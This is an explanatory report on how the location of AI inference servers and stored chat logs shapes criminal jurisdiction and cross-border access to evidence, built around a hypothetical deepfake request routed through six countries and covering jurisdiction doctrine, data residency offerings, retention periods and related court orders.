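# How the location of AI servers and stored outputs affects criminal jurisdiction and access to evidence

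## The two powers a state needs: to try the crime and to obtain the evidence

Criminal jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its criminal law to people and events, and to enforce that law. Most of the rules developed around people, goods and ships, which are in one place at a time. With a chatbot, the user, the company that offers the service, the computers that produce the answer and the stored records may all be in different countries. When someone uses an AI system to commit a crime, the question of which states may try the offender is therefore separate from the question of which states can obtain the evidence. International law treats the two quite differently, and a state can have the power to do one but not the other.

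An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data. Inference means running the trained model on an input, such as a typed request, to produce an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. This happens on computers in a data centre, often far from the user, and its location may bear on where a crime happened. The provider is the company that offers the service to users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The cloud host is the company that runs the data centre, and may also be the provider. A log is a stored record of a request, its output or how the system handled them, and where the logs are stored affects who can obtain them as evidence.

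In this hypothetical case, the people, computers and records are spread across six countries. A Canadian user in Toronto asks a chatbot to make a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image, of a French woman who lives in Lyon. A California company runs the chatbot. Its system sends the request to computers in Norway, where the inference takes place, because a nearer site is full. The company keeps the user's chat history in Ireland, with a backup in Germany. It keeps the safety flag, a log entry marking the request as a possible breach of its rules, in Virginia.

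In January 2026 Paris prosecutors added sexual deepfakes made by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to an existing inquiry into the platform. The offence carries two years in prison and a fine of 60,000 euros, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a month later French police, together with the EU police agency Europol, searched X's Paris office. They could do this because X had an office there.

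### Prescribing, hearing and enforcing

Lawyers usually divide jurisdiction into three powers. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) sets out the American version. The power to prescribe is a country's ability to make its law applicable to people and conduct. The power to adjudicate is its ability to subject people to the process of its courts. The power to enforce is its ability to compel compliance or punish noncompliance, and it covers searches, seizures and arrests. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) uses the same division.

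Ryngaert points out in *International jurisdiction law* that jurisdiction to adjudicate, the power of a state's courts to hear a case, matters mainly in civil disputes, where a court in one country may decide a case under another country's law. Criminal courts generally apply their own state's law, so if the state may prescribe law for the conduct, its courts may hear the case. If the defendant is abroad, the other state must arrest them and hand them over, and both are acts of enforcement by that state. The two powers to consider for crime are therefore the power to prescribe and the power to enforce.

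A state cannot lawfully enforce a law that it had no right to apply, as the UN's International Law Commission noted in a 2006 study of jurisdiction beyond borders. But a state's right to apply a law does not give it the right to enforce that law everywhere.

### The Lotus judgment

The limit on enforcement goes back to a dispute over a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus struck a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus continued to Constantinople, where Turkish police began an investigation. On 5 August they asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore to give evidence, and arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent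 Court of International Justice in The Hague, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule entitling it to try a foreigner for something done on a French ship. Turkey replied that it could hold the trial unless a rule forbade it. The judges split evenly in 1927, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

The Permanent Court of International Justice based its reasoning on where a state acts. A state may not use its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Within its own territory, the Court found, a state has wide discretion to let its courts deal with acts that took place abroad, limited only by particular prohibitions. In one of the Court's examples, a warship is present when a foreign vessel collides with a ship flying the warship's flag. Sending an officer from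 the warship aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence would break international law. So Turkey could lawfully try Demons, but its navy could not have boarded the Lotus at sea to collect evidence. Turkish police got their evidence because the ship sailed into a Turkish port, whereas a data centre in Norway remains outside the territory of any other state investigating a crime.

The judgment's ban on acting abroad without consent remains the standard rule. *Investigative Jurisdiction* (Shurson, 2025), a study of cross-border digital evidence, recounts a later case in which the International Court of Justice found that the British navy had intervened unlawfully when it gathered evidence by force on Albanian territory. The broad freedom the judgment gave states to judge acts done abroad was contested from the start. Judge Loder argued in his dissent that a state's criminal law cannot apply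 to what a foreigner does in a foreign country unless a treaty or a generally accepted exception allows it. Ryngaert finds that this freedom is broader than what states do in practice. They look for a recognised ground before they prosecute, and the list they draw on dates from 1935.

### The grounds for applying criminal law

That list is in Harvard Research's *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime*, a draft treaty by American scholars. They compared national criminal codes and found five grounds on which states claimed the right to punish, some much better accepted than others.

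Territory was the only basis for jurisdiction that every state treated as fundamental. Under the draft, a state has jurisdiction over any crime committed "in whole or in part" on its territory, and over people who take part in such a crime from outside. The words "in part" cover both the state where the conduct began (subjective territoriality) and the state where it was completed (objective territoriality). In the invented case, the conduct began in Toronto, where the user typed. It is less obvious whether it was completed in Norway, where the computers produced the image, or in Toronto, where the image appeared on the screen. International law does not settle this because it leaves each state to define the elements of offences in its own code, and national rules on the place of a crime differ.

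A state's power to try a crime may have an outer limit. Ryngaert argues that the state needs a genuine connection with the offence. He doubts that a fleeting one, such as an email passing through a local server, should be enough, since the sender could hardly foresee that country's law applying. But he concedes that other states have barely protested when courts relied on such links. Unless states object, any such limit gives defendants little protection.

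Jurisdiction based on effects is closely related to jurisdiction based on territory, but the American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, treats them in separate sections. One recognises jurisdiction over conduct within a state's territory, and the other over conduct with "a substantial effect" there. Unlike objective territoriality, the effects ground does not require any element of the crime to occur in the state. This difference did not matter in the Lotus case, because a death is an element of manslaughter, but it could matter a good deal with a deepfake. If a statute punishes making the image, the distress of the woman in Lyon is a consequence of the crime but not an element of it. If the statute punishes showing the image to others, and someone in France sees it, then part of the crime has arguably happened in France.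 The International Law Commission described reliance on effects alone as more controversial in criminal law than reliance on territory, though it noted that courts had recently begun to rely on effects in criminal cases.

The offender's nationality is the next ground, and all states accept it in some form. Canada could rely on it even if its citizen had typed the request on holiday in Mexico. The Harvard draft extends it to companies, so the United States could in principle use it against the California provider if the provider had committed an offence. Common law countries tend to reserve this ground for serious crimes, and others require double criminality, meaning the act must also be a crime where it took place.

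The victim's nationality is a more disputed basis for jurisdiction. The Harvard Research scholars found that a considerable number of states claimed it and others contested it, and they left it out of their draft. Opposition has since faded. According to Ryngaert, the United States arguably last protested another state's use of it in 1886. States that use it mostly reserve it for more serious offences. It would give France a claim to jurisdiction over the user without having to show that anything happened in Lyon.

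States may also punish acts abroad that threaten their security or basic functions, such as espionage or counterfeiting. A fake picture of a private citizen poses no such threat. If the user had asked the chatbot for a forged French passport, France could have invoked this protective ground, since the Harvard draft expressly covers passports. The remaining ground, universality, requires no link to the state, but it covers only piracy, torture, war crimes and a few offences of similar gravity.

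Several states can satisfy these tests at once. The Permanent Court of International Justice thought it only natural that France and Turkey should each be able to prosecute the whole incident, not just the part aboard their own ship. International law does not rank the grounds for jurisdiction. In practice, the state where the crime took place often prosecutes first because the suspect is more likely to be there.

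### When the right to try and the proof come apart

One traditional argument for territorial jurisdiction is that a crime tends to leave its traces where it happens. Ryngaert still gives this as a reason why territorial jurisdiction causes so little friction. The assumption is fair for a stabbing or a burglary, where the state with the best claim to try the offender also has the witnesses, the weapon and the fingerprints. But when a company stores records wherever suits its network, there is no reason to expect them to be in the state with the best claim to try the crime.

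Shurson gives the example of a murder in Paris. The victim is a French citizen living in France, and the suspect is also French, so France clearly has the power to try the case. But the police believe that the suspect planned the killing by email, and his email service is American. US law generally forbids the company to disclose the contents of messages without an order from a US court, so the French police have to ask the United States for help, which can delay the investigation considerably. The crime's only connection to the United States is the suspect's choice of email service.

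In another of her examples, London police want the email account of a suspect who uses an American company with an Irish subsidiary. The messages are on servers in Iceland, with some copies in the UK, and the suspect's name and address are stored in Ireland. The data might be considered located in any of four countries, even leaving aside messages still in transit.

A state may also be able to obtain the evidence but not to try the crime. Irish police can enter a data centre in Ireland as they can enter any other building there. In the deepfake case, that puts the chat history, probably the best piece of evidence, within their physical reach. Yet the user, the victim and the provider are all elsewhere, and it is hard to see which ground would let Ireland try the user. If Ireland has no offence of its own to investigate, its control over the building is mostly useful to another state that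 asks for help.

A state does not lose its right to try a case because it cannot enforce its law abroad. The International Law Commission noted that some national courts had taken this view, and cited a German case on Holocaust denial over the internet and a French one against Yahoo. A state may keep this right even when its enforcement is unlawful. After US agents had a suspect abducted from Mexico, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the abduction did not bar his trial. But a conviction requires proof as well as a court with jurisdiction, and a law that a state cannot enforce abroad may have no practical effect unless other states cooperate.

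It is now disputed how strictly borders limit enforcement when the evidence is data. Sending an officer to Norway to remove a hard drive is plainly unlawful without Norway's consent. It is less clear whether an officer in Lyon may send a binding order to a company in California. Shurson regards such an order as an exercise of enforcement power because it is backed by penalties, but argues that international law should allow it within limits. She would require the state to have jurisdiction over the provider as well as over the crime. If jurisdiction over the crime were enough, any state with a claim over an offence could demand records from any company in the world. Ryngaert considers the lawfulness of these orders unsettled because the states that issue them are mostly Western.

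In the hypothetical case, Canada and France have the most natural claims to try the user, but the provider keeps none of its records in either country. All six states have some link with the case, but each link leaves a question unresolved.

| State | Link with the case | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The user typed the request in Toronto | How could Canadian police obtain logs that are all abroad? |
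| France | The woman lives in Lyon | Is harm to her enough for a French trial, and who would supply the proof? |
| United States | The provider is in California and the safety flag in Virginia | Can US authorities make the company produce what it keeps in Ireland and Germany? |
| Norway | The inference ran there | Does a brief computation make this a Norwegian crime, and is anything left to seize? |
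| Ireland | The chat history is there | May Irish police take it for a foreign prosecution, and on whose request? |
| Germany | The backup is there | Can another state get the copy from Germany without going through Ireland? |

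## How a request to an AI model is assigned to a data centre

Norway is involved in the hypothetical case only because the provider's system sent the request there. The user did not choose Norway and would not have known that the request went there. Large AI services routinely move requests between countries, within limits that depend on what the customer has bought.

### The path of a request

After the user in Toronto types the request, the app encrypts it and sends it to the service's internet address. A server called an entry point accepts the connection and decrypts the request. This server is often near the user, even when the model runs elsewhere. According to Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed*, Google decrypts traffic sent to its global addresses as close to the user as possible to reduce delay.

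Ordinary computers then check the user's account and usage limits. A load balancer, software that spreads work across machines, assigns the request to a region (a named group of data centres in one area) and to machines there that hold the model in memory. Inference runs on accelerators, chips designed for the heavy arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The output usually returns to the user through the entry point.

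These steps can take place in different countries. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, some business customers can keep all GPU work on their content in a chosen region, but OpenAI may still check logins, route requests and extract text from uploaded PDFs elsewhere.

### What decides the region

Distance is a fairly minor constraint on which data centre handles a request. *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), puts the typical network delay at 5 milliseconds between Zurich and Milan and 29 between Zurich and Spain. A language model usually takes seconds to answer, so few users would notice the difference.

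That leaves companies free to send work wherever they have spare chips. Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, can route requests according to each region's current capacity. Telnyx, a smaller provider with GPUs in five regions, first tries the region nearest to the address that the customer calls. If that region is full or out of order, Telnyx uses the one with the next-shortest delay instead of refusing the request. Accidents can also change the conditions for routing. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) cites damage to submarine cables in the Red Sea and a heat problem at Microsoft's West Europe region as events that affected speed and availability.

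Sending work abroad also saves money. Demand rises and falls with the local time of day, so a company that buys enough chips for the busiest hour in every region leaves many of them idle at night. In tests reported in *SkyWalker* (2025), a load balancer that sent requests across regions to use these idle chips cut total cost by 25% compared with serving each region from its own machines. AWS charges about 10% less for one Claude model if it may run the request anywhere in the world, and Anthropic charges 10% more to keep inference with its recent models in the United States, according to its *Data residency* page.

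The region must also have a model that can handle the request. In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI's in-region option for ChatGPT runs only GPT-5.2 and does not support image generation, so it could not process a request for a deepfake image.

The customer's contract limits which data centres can process a request, but the customer may not be the person who typed it. If a provider in California rents chips from a cloud host, the provider chooses among the locations the host offers, and a user in Toronto never sees those options.

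### What the main services promise

Companies use the term "data residency" for a promise to keep data in a chosen place. The promise may cover storage, inference or both, and buyers can easily mistake one for the other.

All five of the main services offer inference with no fixed location. Google warned in its 2025 Cloud documentation that customers who use its global address cannot control or know which region handles a request. Even an address in a particular country may not show where inference runs. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers who used Anthropic's Claude models through Microsoft's cloud could have a Swedish address while the inference ran anywhere in the world.

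Several services offer a wider area as a compromise. Bedrock can keep a request within a geography such as the United States or the EU, and AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* states that the list of regions for each such option will never change. Microsoft makes no such promise about its "EU data zone" and may add regions without notice. In May 2026 the zone included regions in Norway and Switzerland, which are not in the EU. OpenAI's European area also covers Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which includes Norway. A French company that buys "European" processing could therefore have its requests answered in Norway.

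Single-region options are stricter, to varying degrees. AWS's *Regional availability by models* states that in-region requests never leave the chosen region. Microsoft's documentation also says that standard regional processing takes place in the chosen region, but Timewell, a Japanese site, quotes newer Microsoft wording that allows movement between regions within one geography. Google promises to keep requests within a country or a wider area, depending on the model. An earlier version of the Google Cloud documentation gave no guarantee for some regional addresses, including those in the Middle East.

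An AI request can be processed in a different country from the one where its content is stored. OpenAI lets eligible business customers store content in any of ten areas, including Canada, but promises local inference in three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A Toronto company that chose Canada could therefore have its content stored there while GPUs in another country processed its requests. Neither this scheme nor the one in Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*, which covers certain business plans, lets ordinary consumers choose a location.

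| Service | Where inference may run | Where stored data stays | Overflow and other exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (Bedrock) | One region, a geography such as the EU, or worldwide | Customer logs stay in the region where the request began | Overflow within the geography or worldwide; AWS may store prompts and outputs in some destination regions to detect abuse |
| Microsoft | One region, a data zone, or worldwide | The chosen geography | Overflow within the zone or worldwide; newer wording also allows it between regions of one geography |
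| Google Cloud | A country or wider area, the US or EU, or worldwide | The chosen location | Overflow within the promised area or worldwide |
| OpenAI | The US, Europe or the UAE for eligible customers; otherwise no fixed place | Ten areas for eligible customers | In the seven areas with storage only, inference may run outside |
| Anthropic | The US or worldwide | The US, through a separate setting | No overflow abroad under the US setting; worldwide otherwise |

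None of these companies describes an exception that would let it run inference outside a promised boundary when a region is full. They mostly set boundaries wide enough to handle the overflow inside them. A customer who chooses a narrow boundary accepts a greater risk that requests will be refused. Google recommends its global address partly because it reduces errors caused by a lack of capacity.

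### Why the invented request went to Norway

Suppose the user in Toronto typed the request at nine in the evening. The entry point was probably in or near the city. The load balancer then had to find a site with the image model in memory and chips free to run it. The user was an ordinary consumer and had no contract limiting the search to Canada or North America.

The nearest suitable site was full, so the system could queue the request, refuse it or send it elsewhere. It sent the request to Norway because chips there were more likely to be idle at three in the morning, when local demand is low, and crossing the Atlantic added only a fraction of a second to a task that might take many seconds. The finished picture then came back to Toronto.

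Under a different contract, the request could have been processed in a different country. A setting like Anthropic's US-only option would have kept it in the United States, and with a strict single-region product it might have failed. Bedrock would not have used Norway either, since AWS lists a region in Stockholm but none in Norway. Microsoft's global option could have sent the request to Norway. The place of inference thus depended on a company's purchase and on how busy the machines were that evening, neither of which has much to do with the crime.

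### When one answer is computed in several places

A provider can also divide the work on one answer between more than one destination. A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage engineers call prefill. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. The model keeps intermediate results for every token in a working memory, the key-value cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole prompt for each new token.

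Reading a prompt needs computing power, while writing the answer depends more on fast memory, so large services often use separate machines for the two. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), the Mooncake, NVIDIA Dynamo and DeepSeek systems all do this. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a production-tested version. The writing machine reserves space in its memory and sends the addresses of that space to the reading machine. The reading machine processes the prompt and copies the resulting cache across, one layer of the model at a time. The writing machine counts the transfers as they arrive and begins the answer once it has them all.

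Both machines normally sit in the same data centre because the cache is too large to send far. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), researchers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University measured how quickly a server produces this cache. A server with eight GPUs produced about 60 gigabits per second when it read 32,000-token prompts with the MiniMax-M2.5 model. The researchers calculated that a cluster of 512 GPUs would need an outgoing connection of 3.8 terabits per second. With Ring-2.5-1T, which is designed to keep a much smaller cache, the cluster would need only about 170 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can carry.

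The researchers therefore propose a system in which one data centre processes long prompts and another generates the answers. In a case study with an internal Moonshot model, it handled 54% more work than a conventional system, but only about 15% more when the hardware cost the same. The system is still a research design. It keeps short prompts at the local site, so a one-line request for a picture would probably gain nothing from it.

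A conversation can also move between machines from one message to the next. For each message, Mooncake and DeepSeek pick the machine that will generate the answer based on how busy each machine is, then send it the full cache. This makes no legal difference within one data centre. But if the links between data centres become fast enough, a prompt could be processed in one country and its answer generated in another, and two messages in the same chat could also be handled in different countries.

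Li and Du's research system runs several copies of the same request at once, using different models and locations, and returns the result from the highest-ranked copy that succeeds. Li and Du simulated the network conditions between locations, so their experiments do not show that any commercial chatbot works this way. If one did, a computer in a third country might complete an illegal image that the user never received.

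Volunteers can also divide up a model that is too large for any one of their computers. In Petals, an open-source system released in 2022, each participant's machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its results over the internet to the next machine. Computers in several countries may contribute to every word of an answer. This arrangement is the hardest for a court to deal with because there may be no central company with a record of which machines took part.

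### Proving afterwards where inference ran

For a commercial service, the most useful evidence is likely to be the company's own routing record. AWS published a sample from 7 October 2025 that lists Zurich as the region where the customer made the request and, in a field called "inferenceRegion", Spain as the region that processed it. By default the record omits the prompt and the output, so an investigator would have to match it to a particular picture by the time and the account. AWS keeps the record in the region where the request began, so an investigator would have to obtain it from Switzerland to prove that the inference ran in Spain. The customer's bill would be less useful, because AWS charges for cross-region requests at the rates of the region where they began.

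Other services record less. Anthropic sends developers a location field with each answer, but the only available settings are "us" and "global", neither of which could show that a request was processed in Norway. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control inference, notes that Google's request logging for other companies' models does not work with its global address, which is where the location is most uncertain.

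Ansari also identifies a more basic weakness in region records. They show where a service admitted and routed a request, but not which physical chip did the work. The records are also the company's own account, which may be good enough in an ordinary prosecution, where an automatic log made before anyone knew of the crime is hard to dismiss. They are weaker evidence if the company is a suspect or has a reason to deny using data centres in a particular country.

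Investigators might look for independent evidence in network traffic. The user's device may hold the internet address it contacted, but this usually identifies the entry point rather than the data centre. For the invented request, the address could point to Toronto even though the GPUs were in Norway. Response time is also weak evidence of location. In the AWS figures, Stockholm and Ireland have the same 27-millisecond delay from Zurich, and variations in the model's processing time would easily hide even a 27-millisecond difference. Records of traffic between the entry point and the data centre would reveal more, but the company or its cloud host also controls that network.

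Hardware attestation could reduce the need to trust the company. A chip with a protected area for computation signs a statement about the code running there, and an outsider can check the signature. Ansari found that none of the four services in his survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) offered this for inference through its ordinary programming interface, although the underlying technology exists. He estimates that it could take two or three years to add. Even then, a signature that identifies a chip and its software does not by itself show which country the chip is in. A court would also need a trustworthy record of the chip's location, and the system would have to create the signature when it ran the request, since nobody could produce it later.

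In the invented case, the prosecution would therefore depend mainly on the California provider's records. The routing log could show that the request went to Norway. Deployment and capacity records could support this by showing that the Norwegian site was running the image model at that minute and the nearer site was full. Norwegian police might find none of these records in the data centre.

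## What is stored after the answer, where the copies lie and for how long

After the picture reached Toronto, the chips in Norway began processing other requests. Most of what remains of the exchange is in the provider's storage. How useful it is to a court depends on which records the provider created, where it stored the copies and when it deletes them.

### What each record could prove

The chat history is usually the best record because it contains both the user's typed request and the chatbot's answer, which can show whether the chatbot supplied what the user asked for. Account and payment data, such as an email address, a bank card or the internet addresses used to log in, connect the chat to a person. That connection may still need support from other evidence, since someone else could have used the account.

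Businesses that build their own apps on a model reach it through an application programming interface (API). An API log identifies the business that sent the request but not necessarily the person who typed it, so investigators may have to ask the app's developer for that person's name.

Many providers also run safety classifiers, programs that score requests and outputs for possible rule violations. A classifier's flag can show when the provider's system detected a problem, which could matter if the provider is a suspect. The flag is weak proof of the crime because classifiers make mistakes. A human reviewer's notes are stronger evidence of what the company knew. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company logs each time a reviewer opens retained content from business customers of its most capable models, and reviewers cannot alter that log.

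An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as sending emails or running code, also leaves a record of its actions. Logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions and the agent's use of other software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs miss failures in how people delegate to an AI system and oversee it. In a fraud trial, a log might show that an agent made a payment but not whether the user understood or approved it. The bank would have its own record of the payment, possibly in another country.

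The system prompt, the standing instructions the provider or developer gives the model, can show what the chatbot had been told to refuse. The model version identifies which model answered. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, contain no record of individual requests. An expert could use them to test whether the model can make such a picture, but the test would not prove that the model made the particular picture at issue.

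### What vanishes and what reaches a disk

During inference, the accelerator's memory holds the request, the intermediate results and the output. It loses its contents when the power goes off, and on a busy machine new requests overwrite old ones within seconds or minutes.

The key-value cache, the model's working memory for text, can last longer. OpenAI may store an encrypted copy on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours, so a trace of a text request may remain at the place of inference for that long. To make sense of it, investigators would need the decryption key and probably also the model, because the cache consists of numbers the model computed from the text.

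Some files are stored on disk only briefly. When an API customer asks to collect an answer later, OpenAI stores the answer on disk for about ten minutes. It keeps audio outputs for an hour so that a conversation can continue. Most lasting records are those the provider writes to its databases, such as chat histories and safety logs.

### How one chat comes to exist in three countries

In the invented case, the provider's system saves the request and the picture in its main database in Ireland. The database then copies the new entry to other machines, often in separate buildings nearby. This copying, called replication, keeps the service running if one machine fails. Each night the system also saves a backup in Germany, in case a fault or an attack destroys all the Irish copies. The safety classifier sends its flag to a separate database in Virginia, so the chat and the record about it are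 spread across three countries.

*Cloud Digital Forensic Readiness* (Akilal and Kechadi, 2025) gives an example of how many countries one investigation can involve. A Spanish officer investigates a crime against Spanish victims by an American who lives in the UK. The evidence is stored in Ireland, and an American company processes it in Asian data centres.

Deletion reaches the copies at different times. When the user presses "delete", the app immediately hides the chat and marks it for removal. Later, a cleanup program erases the entry from the main database, and the replicas copy that change. The backup stays unchanged because engineers rarely remove single entries from backups and often lock them so that attackers cannot alter them. The chat therefore remains in Germany until the whole backup expires.

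A provider can avoid this delay by encrypting each user's data with a separate key, because destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to erase deleted consumer chats within 30 days, but neither mentions backups in its retention policy. An investigator who hears that a chat is gone should therefore ask about backups.

### Current retention periods

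Lightcap (2025), writing as OpenAI's chief operating officer, set out how long the company keeps ChatGPT data in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for consumer use of Claude. Both companies make exceptions for legal duties and for security or misuse.

| Record | Normal retention |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
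| OpenAI API logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| Conversations stored through OpenAI's API | Until the customer deletes them |
| Claude consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude consumer chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years for the content and 7 years for the safety scores |
| Claude consumer chats that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
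| Feedback on Claude | 5 years |

The exception for flagged content helps investigators because a criminal request is more likely than an ordinary one to trigger a classifier. OpenAI gives no fixed retention period for flagged API content. It may keep abuse logs beyond 30 days when the law requires it or when this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

Retention can also make the place of inference more important. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If AWS sends a request to another region for processing, it stores the prompt and output there. A request from Zurich that AWS processed in Spain could therefore leave the routing record in Switzerland and the content in Spain.

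AWS tells customers that it shares the content with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic tells them that the retained data stays in AWS. Because these descriptions differ, an investigator would be wise to ask both companies.

### What zero retention and confidential computing leave

Under a zero-retention contract, a provider promises not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. These contracts are for businesses. As Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported, OpenAI's version does not cover consumer plans, so the user in Toronto could not have had one.

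Even with such a contract, the provider still has account, billing and usage records. These could show that a business sent a request at a certain time, but not what it asked. The business may have its own copy of the content. If it runs an image app, the prompt and the picture may be in the app's database, so investigators would have to approach the business instead of the provider, perhaps in a different country.

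Providers now disagree about whether zero retention is safe for their strongest models. Some attacks become visible only across many requests, and since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from businesses that previously had zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's two alternatives. In the first, the content stays on computers that the customer controls, automated systems look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem. In the second, OpenAI stores the content but the customer holds the encryption keys, so a court could order OpenAI to hand over the files and receive nothing it could read.

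OpenAI keeps suspected images of child sexual abuse for human review even under zero retention, because US law requires it to report them. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for some models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Confidential computing uses a chip's protected area to hide data from the cloud host while the program runs. Police who seized such a server in Norway while it was running would probably find only encrypted data. But a provider could run a model this way and still save every chat to an ordinary database in Ireland. If it saved no chats, investigators would have to rely on account records, network traffic and any hardware attestation.

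### The court order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

A retention policy describes what a company plans to do, and a court can override it. The clearest example is the civil suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. Other publishers later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how it used their work, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

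Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI had still not committed to doing so by 13 May 2025, when Wang's *Order* (2025) required it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The duty applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

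The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had none of their content stored. The order could not bring back chats that OpenAI had already erased.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused within days. OpenAI then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought the court could infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to someone who had used a chatbot to commit a crime.

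The parties agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

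The exclusion depended on where the request came from, not on who appeared in the answer. If the user in Toronto had made a picture of the French woman with ChatGPT in June 2025 and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would still have had to keep it. The exclusion would have covered a similar request from a user in Lyon.

Preserving data does not automatically give anyone access to it. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved chats, and only to meet legal obligations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million output logs. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" about ChatGPT's training.

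### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs without a court order, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use such systems in their work. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period.

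These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and some biometric identification. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

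Article 12 leaves most of the content of the logs open but is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs of such use must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result.

A general chatbot is not high-risk just because someone can use it to commit a crime, so these articles would probably not require the California provider to keep the deepfake request. A separate amendment, in force since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the safeguards are inadequate. The ban does not itself require the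 provider to log requests.

The European Commission's AI Office can order companies it supervises to retain data it needs to check compliance. The Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. But its order would stop the company from erasing the data, and police could then seek the data from the company separately.

### Why running the prompt again may not recreate the answer

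If the log is gone, investigators who type the same request into the same chatbot would probably get a different answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. If an answer is 200 tokens long and each token had a 90% chance of being picked, the chance of getting exactly the same answer again is 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion.

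Many image models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The starting noise comes from a number called a seed, and a different seed gives a different picture. To recreate a picture, the provider would therefore need to have stored the seed as well as the prompt.

The same prompt can produce different answers even without deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects every later token.

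The provider may also have updated the model, its system prompt or its safety filters since the crime, or withdrawn the product, as OpenAI did with its Videos API on 24 September 2026. Rerunning a prompt can help show that a model was capable of producing a certain kind of picture, but only a stored record or a copy of the picture can show what the user received.

### What would remain in the invented case

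Suppose the user deletes the chat on the second day and the company erases it from its main database 30 days later. The company makes nightly backups, keeps each one for 90 days, and does not use a separate encryption key for each user. The safety flag contains the account number, the time and a score for sexual content, but no copy of the request or picture. The company keeps the flag for seven years, as Anthropic does with its safety scores. No authority has yet told the company to preserve anything.

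| Place | After one day | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The model's weights, some technical logs and perhaps an encrypted cache about to expire | Probably only weights, possibly of a newer model |
| Ireland | The full chat, including the picture | Nothing from the chat |
| Germany | A backup of the full chat | Backups that still contain the full chat |
| Virginia | The safety flag | The safety flag |

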